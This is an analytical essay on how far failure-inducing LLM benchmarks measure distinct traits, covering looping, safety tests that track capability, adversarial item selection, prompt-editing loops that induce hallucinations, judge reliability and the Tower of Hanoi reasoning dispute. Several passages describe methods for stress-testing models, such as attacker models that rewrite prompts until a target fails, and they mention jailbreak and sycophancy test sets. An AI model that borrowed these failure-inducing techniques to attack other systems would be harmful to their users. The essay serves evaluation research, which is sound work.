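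Even if all twelve models were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.95 for statement loops, and from just below zero to about 0.85 for numerical loops.

The other sampling settings provide more evidence.

| Setting | Statement loops, 12 models | Statement loops, without the four R1 models | Numerical loops, 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative (temperature 0.1) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
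| Balanced (0.6) | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Explorative (1.0) | No loops on SuperGPQA | No loops on SuperGPQA | 0.65 |

Statement loops are more common at the conservative setting, so it is the better test of agreement for them. The eight remaining models produced 59 statement loops on SuperGPQA at that setting, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.78. The correlation of 0.26 at the balanced setting therefore probably reflects a shortage of loops more than a lack of agreement. But the 0.78 mostly reflects differences between model families. The two Phi models and gpt-oss-20B take the top three places on both benchmarks, and the other five models all belong to the Qwen family or are built on it.

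Numerical loop rates are less consistent across benchmarks. The Phi models have the highest rates on SuperGPQA at every setting but rank tenth and eleventh on LoopBench at the conservative setting. About a third of their LoopBench replies at that setting ended in statement loops, which may have left fewer to end in numerical loops.

At low temperature, LoopBench seems to identify families of models that also get stuck repeating sentences on exam questions. It does not predict well how often they do so. At the balanced setting, Phi-4-reasoning's rate of statement loops was 13% on LoopBench and zero on SuperGPQA, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's was 45% on LoopBench and 6% on SuperGPQA. Duan and colleagues used the same detectors and sampling settings on both tests, which may make the tests agree more than two independently designed ones would.

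### Separating a tendency from general ability

Two tests can agree without measuring what their names suggest. The four R1 models may loop on both because they are prone to looping, or because they are weaker models that get stuck more often on anything hard. Kearns sets out a way to separate such explanations, the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of unobserved abilities or tendencies, called factors, that underlie them. L is the table of loadings, the weights of each factor in each score, and e is the list of errors specific to each test. If one factor were a tendency to loop, convergent validity would require loop rates on different tests to have clearly positive loadings on it, and discriminant validity would require a mathematics exam to have a smaller loading.

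Kearns fitted this statistical model, with five factors, to 4,395 open language models' scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared, and language models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to score higher on it. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size.

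Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes each factor depend directly on size: f = w log n + ε, where n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects each factor, and ε is the part that size doesn't explain. It also assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, starting from the score a model would get by guessing. In this version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so none dominated.

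The S-shaped curve seems to be the main reason the dominant factor disappeared, though Kearns credits the size term with showing that the factor was illusory. A version in the thesis with the curve but no size term split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also doesn't explain all the agreement between subtasks, because their average correlation was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the estimated effect of size.

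Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a subtask left out of the fitting. For each subtask, Kearns set the weights using the lowest 80% of scores and tested them on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

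None of these subtasks measures looping, but the thesis's method could be applied to it. Researchers would need loop rates from several tests and ability scores for the same models, and far more than twelve models. They should expect a large general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in a factor analysis of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. When scores share that much variance, a correlation between two tests is weak evidence for any specific trait unless the analysis controls for general ability.

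### Safety tests that track ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied this concern to safety tests. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into a single capabilities score, using the weighted sum that varied most across models. This score captured 71% of the variance. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety test, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer behaviour. For comparison, the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

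| Safety test | What it presents to the model | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Standard language tasks with typos, rewordings and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Prompts designed to get past a model's refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
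| Sycophancy | Questions that reveal which answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

These benchmarks all try to make models fail, but only some rank models much as ordinary benchmarks do. The original tasks behind AdvGLUE correlated with capabilities at 0.62, so the adversarial edits did little to change what they measured. ANLI may once have measured something distinct, when the models it targeted were the best available. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities or training compute.

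The scoring rule can decide which group a test falls into. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on the same questions. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at 0.20, and the Brier score at 0.96. For a model that is right with probability p and always states confidence c, the Brier score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

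where lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and says 85% is less well calibrated but scores 0.0575. The second term rewards accuracy, and across models of very different ability it swamps the first.

A test can correlate highly with ability and still be valid, because stronger models may really be harder to mislead. Ren and colleagues accept that such weaknesses will tend to shrink as models improve. But the test then adds little to what an ability benchmark already shows, and a developer can advertise a larger model as a safety advance. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test full of random errors would also have one.

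Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, extended the comparison to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended on how a model formatted its answers, then grouped the other 48 by the concept each was meant to measure. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as tests within either group agreed with each other. But safety tests that shared a label (bias, refusal or detecting unsafe content) often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of poor construction, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

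Their most useful result for looping comes from tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They estimated that sharing a scoring format raised the correlation between two tests about twice as much as sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the effect of concept disappeared. A correlation of 0.81 between two loop rates from the same detector may therefore partly reflect the shared detector.

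Some tests seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, includes a question about a man and a woman who go to the gym together, which asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores did correlate more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. OR-Bench, which counts refusals of harmless requests, passed the same check easily. A failure-inducing benchmark can therefore measure something distinct from ability, but its designers need data from many models to show that it does.

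### Consistency under rewording

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) propose a stronger version of the ability explanation in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions that combined two wordings, two or four worked examples, three levels of stray characters and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 versions.

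Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, all nine models scored between 95% and 97% and gave fully consistent answers to between 81% and 94% of the questions. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer only 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or 48%, of the questions correctly all 24 times. Errors rarely fall at random, since a model that knows an answer usually knows it in any wording, so consistency above 48% is unsurprising. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from mastering a task, and suggest that researchers may have less need to measure it separately.

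If that held for failure-inducing benchmarks, their scores would mostly reflect item difficulty and model ability. But the 92.4% mixes two comparisons, between datasets and between models. In the published scores, about 87% of the variance in performance lies between the six datasets, so the regression mainly shows that models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones. A claim that one model is more susceptible than another depends on comparing them on the same questions, where ability explains less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a reading test, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

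The same problem appears in ToRR, an older benchmark of questions about tables that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite in support. Across datasets, performance and robustness correlate at 0.91. Across fourteen models on a single dataset, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.93 on WikiTableQuestions but only 0.38 on FinQA, which is about financial reports. On FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4%, and the highest robustness, 63%. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies, so a model that is nearly always wrong looks robust.

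The study also leaves out closed models and deliberate attacks. It makes only harmless changes to the prompts, whereas LoopBench puts a model under heavy pressure, so the study's conclusion may not apply to looping.

LoopBench's own figures suggest that looping doesn't reflect weak ability, at least for digits. Across the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of statement loops at the balanced setting falls with size, from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3%, as expected if weaker models loop more. The rate of numerical loops rises, from 18.9% to 22.0% to 26.4%, and it also rises with size at the other two settings. One possible reason is that the larger models keep working through the digits for longer, while the smaller ones stop early with a wrong answer, which LoopBench counts as a pass.

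## What follows from choosing test items because a model fails them

Researchers often build a failure-inducing benchmark by running many candidate prompts on a model and keeping the ones on which it fails. This guarantees a high failure rate when the prompts are selected, but some of those failures may be due to chance. Duan and colleagues chose LoopBench's task types in a similar way, but they don't report dropping individual prompts that a model handled well.

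Suppose a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts 20% of the time, at random. One run produces about 200 failures. If a researcher keeps those 200 prompts and discards the rest, the model's recorded failure rate on the new benchmark is 100%. On a second run, the model fails on about 40 of the 200, or 20%, because the kept prompts are no harder than the discarded ones.

In practice some prompts are harder than others, so more of the failures recur. A prompt with failure probability p has a chance p of entering the benchmark and then a chance p of failing again. The expected failure rate on a rerun is therefore

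(average of p²) / (average of p) = m + v/m

where m is the mean of p across the whole pool and v is its variance. The model fails 20% of the time on average in all three of these pools:

| Pool of prompts | Failure rate at selection | Failure rate on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 20% of the time | 100% | 20% |
| One prompt in ten fails 92% of the time, the others 12% | 100% | 49% |
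| One prompt in five always fails, the others never | 100% | 100% |

Only rerunning the prompts can distinguish these pools. Giving each prompt several chances to fail makes the problem worse, since a prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 67% chance of failing at least once in five tries. At temperature zero, a rerun mostly returns the same reply, so it can't show whether the failure was due to chance in this sense. The failure may still depend on incidental wording, so rewording the prompt is the better check.

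An existence claim survives all this, provided that other people can reproduce the failure. Claims about rates and rankings are more exposed.

### One model's failures as a test for other models

Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 questions, and 100 of those questions are the same for both. The models are equally accurate, but on a benchmark made of A's failures, A fails every question and B fails half. A benchmark made of B's failures reverses the result. Rerunning either benchmark doesn't help, because each model fails the same questions every time.

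This happened in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), an early and influential dataset. Paid writers tried to fool a model at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They saw the model's prediction and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the labels, and the test sets contain only confirmed failures. The first round targeted BERT, a Google model, and the next two targeted versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook. The table shows the accuracy of both models after training on the same two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

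| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1, written to fool BERT | 0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, written to fool RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, written to fool RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher on both ordinary tests but lower on the two rounds that targeted it. The writers fooled a version trained on more data than the one in this table, so the disadvantage extends to closely related models.

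Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that choosing test items because a particular model fails them creates a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from that model, even if it makes just as many. The method can also remove items that test skills the original model has mastered, which narrows the test. Bowman and Dahl conclude that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

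Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the fairness question on a larger scale. They filtered four existing datasets with each of 18 models in turn, dropping the examples that simple classifiers could label correctly using the filtering model's internal representations. Filtering with a stronger model made the remaining examples harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on what was left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places on the set it had filtered, and none rose. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, because the scores fell within a ten-point range, where small differences can change the order.

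Using a panel of models as the filter spreads the handicap across the panel. Suppose eight models vote, and a question stays if fewer than four solve it. One model's vote matters only when exactly three of the others solve the question. The question then stays if this model fails it and is dropped if this model solves it, so a model's own vote can never improve its score. Li (2026) proved this in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* and measured the effect on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points in a panel of eight, but by only 0.39 in a panel of 96. About a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the same models on answers to a differently formatted prompt, which were not used in the vote. That third reflects lasting weaknesses of the models, and the rest seems specific to the answers used in the vote.

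Choosing questions because models fail them can do only limited damage to rankings. MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam benchmark, dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were from the Llama 2 family. Li compared how systems ranked on the original questions and on those that survived, starting with the panel's own members and systems unrelated to them. Among those that scored clearly above guessing on the surviving questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random subsets of the same size. When Li added descendants of the panel's models, 36 reversals were too large to be chance, and in all 36 the system that lost ground was descended from Llama 2.

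Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, let readers check for this effect. They wrote questions that invite common misconceptions and dropped those that the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) consistently answered correctly over several samples, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. On all 817 questions, the largest model had a truth score of 0.209 out of 1, below the 0.236 of a version with 6.7 billion parameters. On the untested questions alone, the largest model scored higher, at 0.284 against 0.258. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but selection would produce a shift in this direction.

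TruthfulQA's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful, mostly holds up under this check. The two smallest GPT-3 models still score higher than the largest on the untested questions. Scores also fall with size in the GPT-Neo/J family, which Lin and colleagues didn't use for filtering.

### The case for hard items, and a hidden cost

Nie and colleagues had a good reason to choose items that a model failed. Models were matching human scores on standard benchmarks within a year or two, partly by exploiting statistical quirks in the data, so high scores could hide real weaknesses. RoBERTa scored above 90% on ordinary tests, but in the second round, 8% of the examples written by people without special training produced a confirmed failure. This rate measures the weakness better than the score on the selected test set does, because it is calculated over all attempts, including those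 that didn't work.

Hard items also separate models with less test data. Bowman and Dahl note that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

Choosing questions because a model fails them also selects for mistakes in the benchmark. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model solves 90% of the other 950. It gets 95 sound questions wrong and is also marked wrong on the 50 faulty ones. A benchmark made of these 145 failures is 34% faulty, compared with 5% for the original pool. With a better model that solves 98% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 72%.

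Phang and colleagues found that stronger filtering models left examples that human labellers agreed on less. They saw this in two of their datasets, where five people had labelled each example. Low agreement may come from real ambiguity or from mistakes, but either way, it is hard to defend a single correct answer.

The practice remains common. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions. They rejected any question the leading models could answer and sent the rest to human reviewers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the benchmark's physics questions, 16 of which had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Without a similar review of the rejected questions, it's unclear how much of that error rate is due to selection. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports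 expert audits of six physics benchmarks, all of which had flaws, including wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions, that made the leading models look substantially worse than they are. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions chosen by a less strict rule, under which a question is accepted if at most three of five models solve it. When two or three models solve a question, its reference answer has some independent support.

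### Hallucination prompts edited until they work

Some researchers now edit prompts until a model fails, instead of picking failures from a fixed pool. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, applied this to hallucination. They started with 500 prompts on ten topics, drawn from seven datasets, in which a model has to answer from a source text. Each prompt went through a loop:

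1. The target model answers the prompt.
2. A judge model scores the answer for hallucination from 0 to 100 and explains the score.
3. An editor model rewrites the prompt in light of the answer, the score and the explanation.
4. The target answers again. From the second edit onward, it also sees the criticism of its last answer and an instruction to hallucinate less.

The loop allows up to five edits for open models and ten for closed ones, and it stops early if the score falls twice in a row. Lee and colleagues kept the edited prompt whose answer scored highest. They ran every prompt once for extrinsic hallucination, where the model adds claims that the source doesn't support, and once for intrinsic hallucination, where it misreads the task or reasons wrongly about it. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B was both target and editor, and Llama-3.1-8B was the judge. The mean score rose from 25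 to 82 for extrinsic hallucination and from 29 to 79 for intrinsic.

The final figures average each prompt's best result over several edits, so they include some luck. The first edit accounts for 24.7 points of the average rise, which suggests that rewriting a prompt once has a large effect. Later edits add another 28.8 points, but repeated attempts could produce a gain of that size without any feedback. In a side experiment, the editor made 200 rewrites of new prompts without seeing any answers or scores, and 77 of the resulting answers scored at least 80. If every prompt had that 38.5% chance on each try, 91% would reach 80 within five tries. In the actual loop, 75.6% of prompts reached 80. Blind retries would do worse than 91% in practice because prompts differ, but Lee and colleagues don't report a run with the same number of edits and no feedback.

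The judge's scores look reasonable. An expert rescored 50 answers and came within 10 points of the judge on 45 of them. A separate automated audit found at least one unsupported claim in 577 of the 1,000 final answers. The judge scored 756 answers at 80 or more, so the audit found no unsupported claim in at least 179 of those. Some of them may contain reasoning errors instead.

More seriously, an edit can change the task. Instructions to stick to the source, or to say when it doesn't contain the answer, appeared in 86% of the original prompts and 64% of the edited ones. In one edited prompt, the user asks for a summary of a news story and invites the model to "add any relevant details that you think are important". A model that adds details from memory has done what the user asked, though the judge may call those details hallucinations.

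Lee and colleagues checked for this. An expert found that 43 of 50 edited prompts were still answerable from the source, and that 35 of the 50 were answerable and also didn't ask for anything beyond it. In a separate human evaluation, 39 of 50 were answerable without outside information. A stricter automated check passed 219 prompts, and 89 of these (41%) still drew unsupported claims. The failure therefore also occurs on fair prompts, but less often than across all the final answers (58%), which suggests that unfair edits inflate the headline scores.

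Lee and colleagues then gave 200 of the prompts edited for Mistral-7B to four other models. The average scores were similar, between 60 and 68, and between 111 and 114 prompts scored at least 80 on each model. On Mistral-7B, 107 did. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they ran Mistral-7B again to get this number, but they probably did, because 75.6% of all the edited prompts had scored at least 80 at selection. That would be about 151 of 200, and a random sample would almost never fall as low as 107.

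If 107 is a fresh result, the rate fell from 76% to 54% when the prompts were run a second time. The replay also left out the criticism that the target had seen during the search. Omitting it should have made failures more common, since the loop succeeded more often without criticism in another test. Mistral-7B did no worse than the other four models on the replay, so these prompts show no sign of the lasting handicap that BERT and RoBERTa had in Nie and colleagues' data.

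For individual prompts, the models hardly agreed. The correlations between any two models' scores on the 200 prompts ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that each model has its own weak points, so a detailed diagnosis needs prompts edited for that model. But random variation would produce the same result. If r<sub>A</sub> is the correlation between two runs of model A on the same prompts, and r<sub>B</sub> the same for model B, then approximately

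observed correlation = true correlation × √(r<sub>A</sub> × r<sub>B</sub>)

If both r values were 0.2, two models with identical weaknesses would show a correlation of only 0.2. Lee and colleagues don't report these values, though measuring them would require only a second run of each model. Selection lowers the correlations further, because removing most of the prompts that Mistral-7B handled well leaves less variation to compare. The models do share some weaknesses, since 20 prompts scored at least 80 on all five, compared with about 11 expected if their scores were unrelated.

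Lee and colleagues describe the scores as a measure of vulnerability under controlled pressure, not of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. Their evidence supports that interpretation for the set as a whole, but it doesn't yet show that a failure on a particular prompt reveals something specific about the model.

### New questions built from old failures

Another way to reduce the role of luck is to study each failure and write new questions based on it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *STRESSEVAL* and argue that it also shows developers what to fix. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 4,100 questions about texts, tables and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), and it failed 449 of them, or 11%. GPT-5.2 then analysed each failure and wrote a card identifying the step where the reasoning broke down and the feature of the question that triggered it. In one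 example, a model has to say which of two plans is cheaper per month, and it compares a monthly price with a yearly one without converting them.

GPT-5.2 generated 1,929 new questions of two kinds from these cards. The reasoning questions contain the same trap, but their source is about invented people and things, so memorised facts can't help. The knowledge questions are new questions about the original source, and answering them requires the same fact that the original question required and the source lacks.

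GPT-5.2 failed on 66% of the new questions. On the reasoning questions alone it failed on 52%, compared with 10% of the original questions behind them. These are new questions, so a lucky failure on an old one can't explain the result directly. (A figure caption describes the final quality filter as keeping "unsolved hard instances", which would bring selection back in, but the stated rule checks only whether a question is answerable and consistent.)

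Chen and colleagues' main experiments don't include a control for this comparison. They could have run the same process on questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly, with cards written about the hardest step. If the model also failed on half of those new questions, the process would simply be good at producing hard questions, and the original failures would have added nothing.

The closest thing to this is a test without the error analysis. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the text questions rose from 14.8% to 68.9%, and the share of questions that human raters thought contained the intended difficulty fell from 93.6% to 48%. So the analysis matters for text, but on knowledge graphs, accuracy rose only from 33.2% to 40.3%.

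The knowledge questions are weaker evidence. They make up 900 of the 1,929 and come from 192 failures, so they are far from independent. The process also treats the original answer key as the missing fact. If GPT-5.2 "failed" a question because the key was wrong, that mistake passes into four or five new questions. Human raters checked that the new questions depended on the missing fact, but not that the key was correct. Because scoring requires an exact match with the key, a model gets no credit for correctly replying that the source doesn't contain the answer.

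The reasoning questions make a better case for diagnosis because their results differ sharply by type of error, which is more useful to a developer than a single overall score. On questions that require a complete list of items before any reasoning, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 15%. GPT-5.2 ranked fourth of ten models overall even though the questions were based on its failures, but Chen and colleagues don't give the other models' scores on the original questions for comparison.

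### Judging replies when almost all of them are failures

Editing prompts until a model fails also makes it hard to check the judges. *ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) ran a similar loop on 45 prompts that tested reasoning, instruction-following and tool use. An attacker model rewrote each prompt up to five times, for example by adding a distraction or a conflicting requirement. Three judge models decided whether the reply was a failure, and a fourth settled any disagreement.

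All 45 prompts eventually produced a failure. Khandelwal chose a weak target, Llama 3.1 8B, and says this result was by design. Since the failure rate can't distinguish between the prompts, Khandelwal also counts the attempts needed to produce a failure. Instruction-following prompts took 2.4 attempts on average, and the other two types took 1.1. Bowman and Dahl similarly suggest comparing how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several models. Such a count treats the models evenly, but it depends on the judges, because the attempts stop when they decide the model has failed.

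Each pair of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of replies, which sounds respectable. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, gives a different picture. It is

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judges voted independently at their usual rates. One judge called 96.7% of replies failures and another 90%, so P<sub>e</sub> = 0.967 × 0.9 + 0.033 × 0.1 = 0.873. They agreed on 86.7%, which gives κ = −0.05. The other pairs had values of −0.05 and −0.11.

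Khandelwal attributes the low values mainly to the lack of variety in the verdicts, which is right but incomplete. The percentages fit the 30 prompts of a pilot study better than the stated 45. If there were 30, one judge passed one reply, the other two passed three each, and no two judges passed the same reply. A judge that failed every reply without reading it would then have agreed with the strictest judge 97% of the time, more than either of the other two judges did.

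The loop makes this worse because the attacker tries again whenever all three judges pass a reply, so the final set leaves out the cases in which the judges agree that nothing went wrong. Lee and colleagues' expert check has a milder version of the problem, since the judge had scored 41 of the 50 answers at 80 or more. To find out whether judges can recognise a good reply, researchers need to show them plenty of good replies, including the ones that such a loop discards.

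## Experiments that change the format of the test

To find out how many of a benchmark's failures come from the test itself, researchers need to keep the model fixed, change one feature that shouldn't matter to what the test is meant to measure, and see whether the failures remain. For example, they could run LoopBench with and without its instruction to skip no steps.

Such experiments can mislead if the changed feature matters to what the test is meant to measure, or if a change that looks small alters several things at once. Both problems came up in a dispute that began in June 2025 over puzzles.

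### Apple's puzzles and the reported collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* on four puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi, with N disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers on a line swap sides.
- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there.
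- Blocks World, in which stacks of blocks have to end up in a new order.

The models had to give a complete list of moves. A simulator checked each move, and an answer failed if any move was illegal. The team collected 25 replies per model at each size. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some puzzle size. This happened at around eight disks on Tower of Hanoi and mostly at three pairs on River Crossing, which need only 11 moves. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on middle sizes, and both failed on the largest. As they neared the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded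 that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Whether the models ran out of room

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was to the length of the answers, since Tower of Hanoi with N disks needs at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves and Lawsen estimates that a model uses about ten tokens to write each one. The last two columns of the table show the chance of a perfect list of moves if each move has the same independent chance of being right.

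| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Listing the solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, so no model could have done it within the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse came at about eight disks, where listing the solution takes about 2,550 tokens, which Lawsen concedes is well inside the limit. Lawsen now attributes the collapse to the models choosing to stop. In one replication, posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there "to avoid making this too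 long".

A model that stops early leaves an incomplete list of legal moves, not a list with a mistake in it. Shojaee and colleagues report that in failed answers, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 with eight. Stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move, so most of these failures look like real errors.

This defence is incomplete because the team analysed only replies that followed the requested format. It doesn't say how many replies it discarded, or whether those included lists that the model had cut short. Two of the reported accuracies, 18.2% and 44.1%, aren't possible with exactly 25 replies, so the number analysed must have varied.

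*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a clear example of an error unrelated to length. Qwen3-4B, a small model, got the first 22 moves right in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At move 23 it illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3, when the shortest solution moves disk 1. It then made more illegal moves, and at move 63 its output stated that all the disks had reached their destination, although the puzzle needs at least 127 moves.

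Tests also differ in whether they count a refusal to continue as a failure. A reply that gives the first 50 moves and says that the pattern continues fails in Apple's simulator but would pass LoopBench's loop detectors.

### Impossible crossings and short programs

Lawsen's best-supported objection is about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger groups, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. The simulator marked every answer to these items wrong, including any that correctly said there was no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these items, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which describes the impossibility only indirectly. They also note that most models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable.

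For Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen changed the required output to a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote such programs with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The result shows that the models know how to solve the puzzle, so their earlier failures weren't due to not knowing the method. But the new format also changed what the test measures. Programs for Tower of Hanoi are very well known, and a model can write one from memory without carrying out a single move. Shojaee and colleagues compare asking for a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Asking for a program is the right choice for someone who needs the puzzle solved, but it doesn't show whether a model can carry out a thousand dependent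 steps without a mistake.

Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one, and the prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for it.

### Replications that fixed the faults

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single reply came near the output limit. Each request started from the position the last one reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

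That rules out the length of the reply as an explanation, but a run still succeeds only if all 255 moves are right, so small error rates compound. Each size also had only ten runs, and ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

When two copies of the model took turns, the results were worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most runs the pair made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without ever finishing. Nobody designed the test to cause this looping. Text-based detectors could miss it, because the wording doesn't necessarily repeat when the moves do.

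On River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and the model did very well. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, while the hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three. This makes sense because with four places, one pair can stay with the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but nobody is separated from their agent and there is very little to keep track of. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles.

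Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the two-person boat, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Those puzzles were always solvable, so fixing the test's impossible puzzles can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple hadn't tested, is better at this puzzle than those models.

### Why accuracy can fall so sharply

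Apple's team also put a solution method in the prompt for the model to follow, and the collapse came at about the same point. For Tower of Hanoi, this is fair evidence that the model has trouble executing a method. For Checker Jumping, the method was trial and error, trying each legal move and backing up from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move comes next, so the lack of improvement there is little evidence of trouble with execution.

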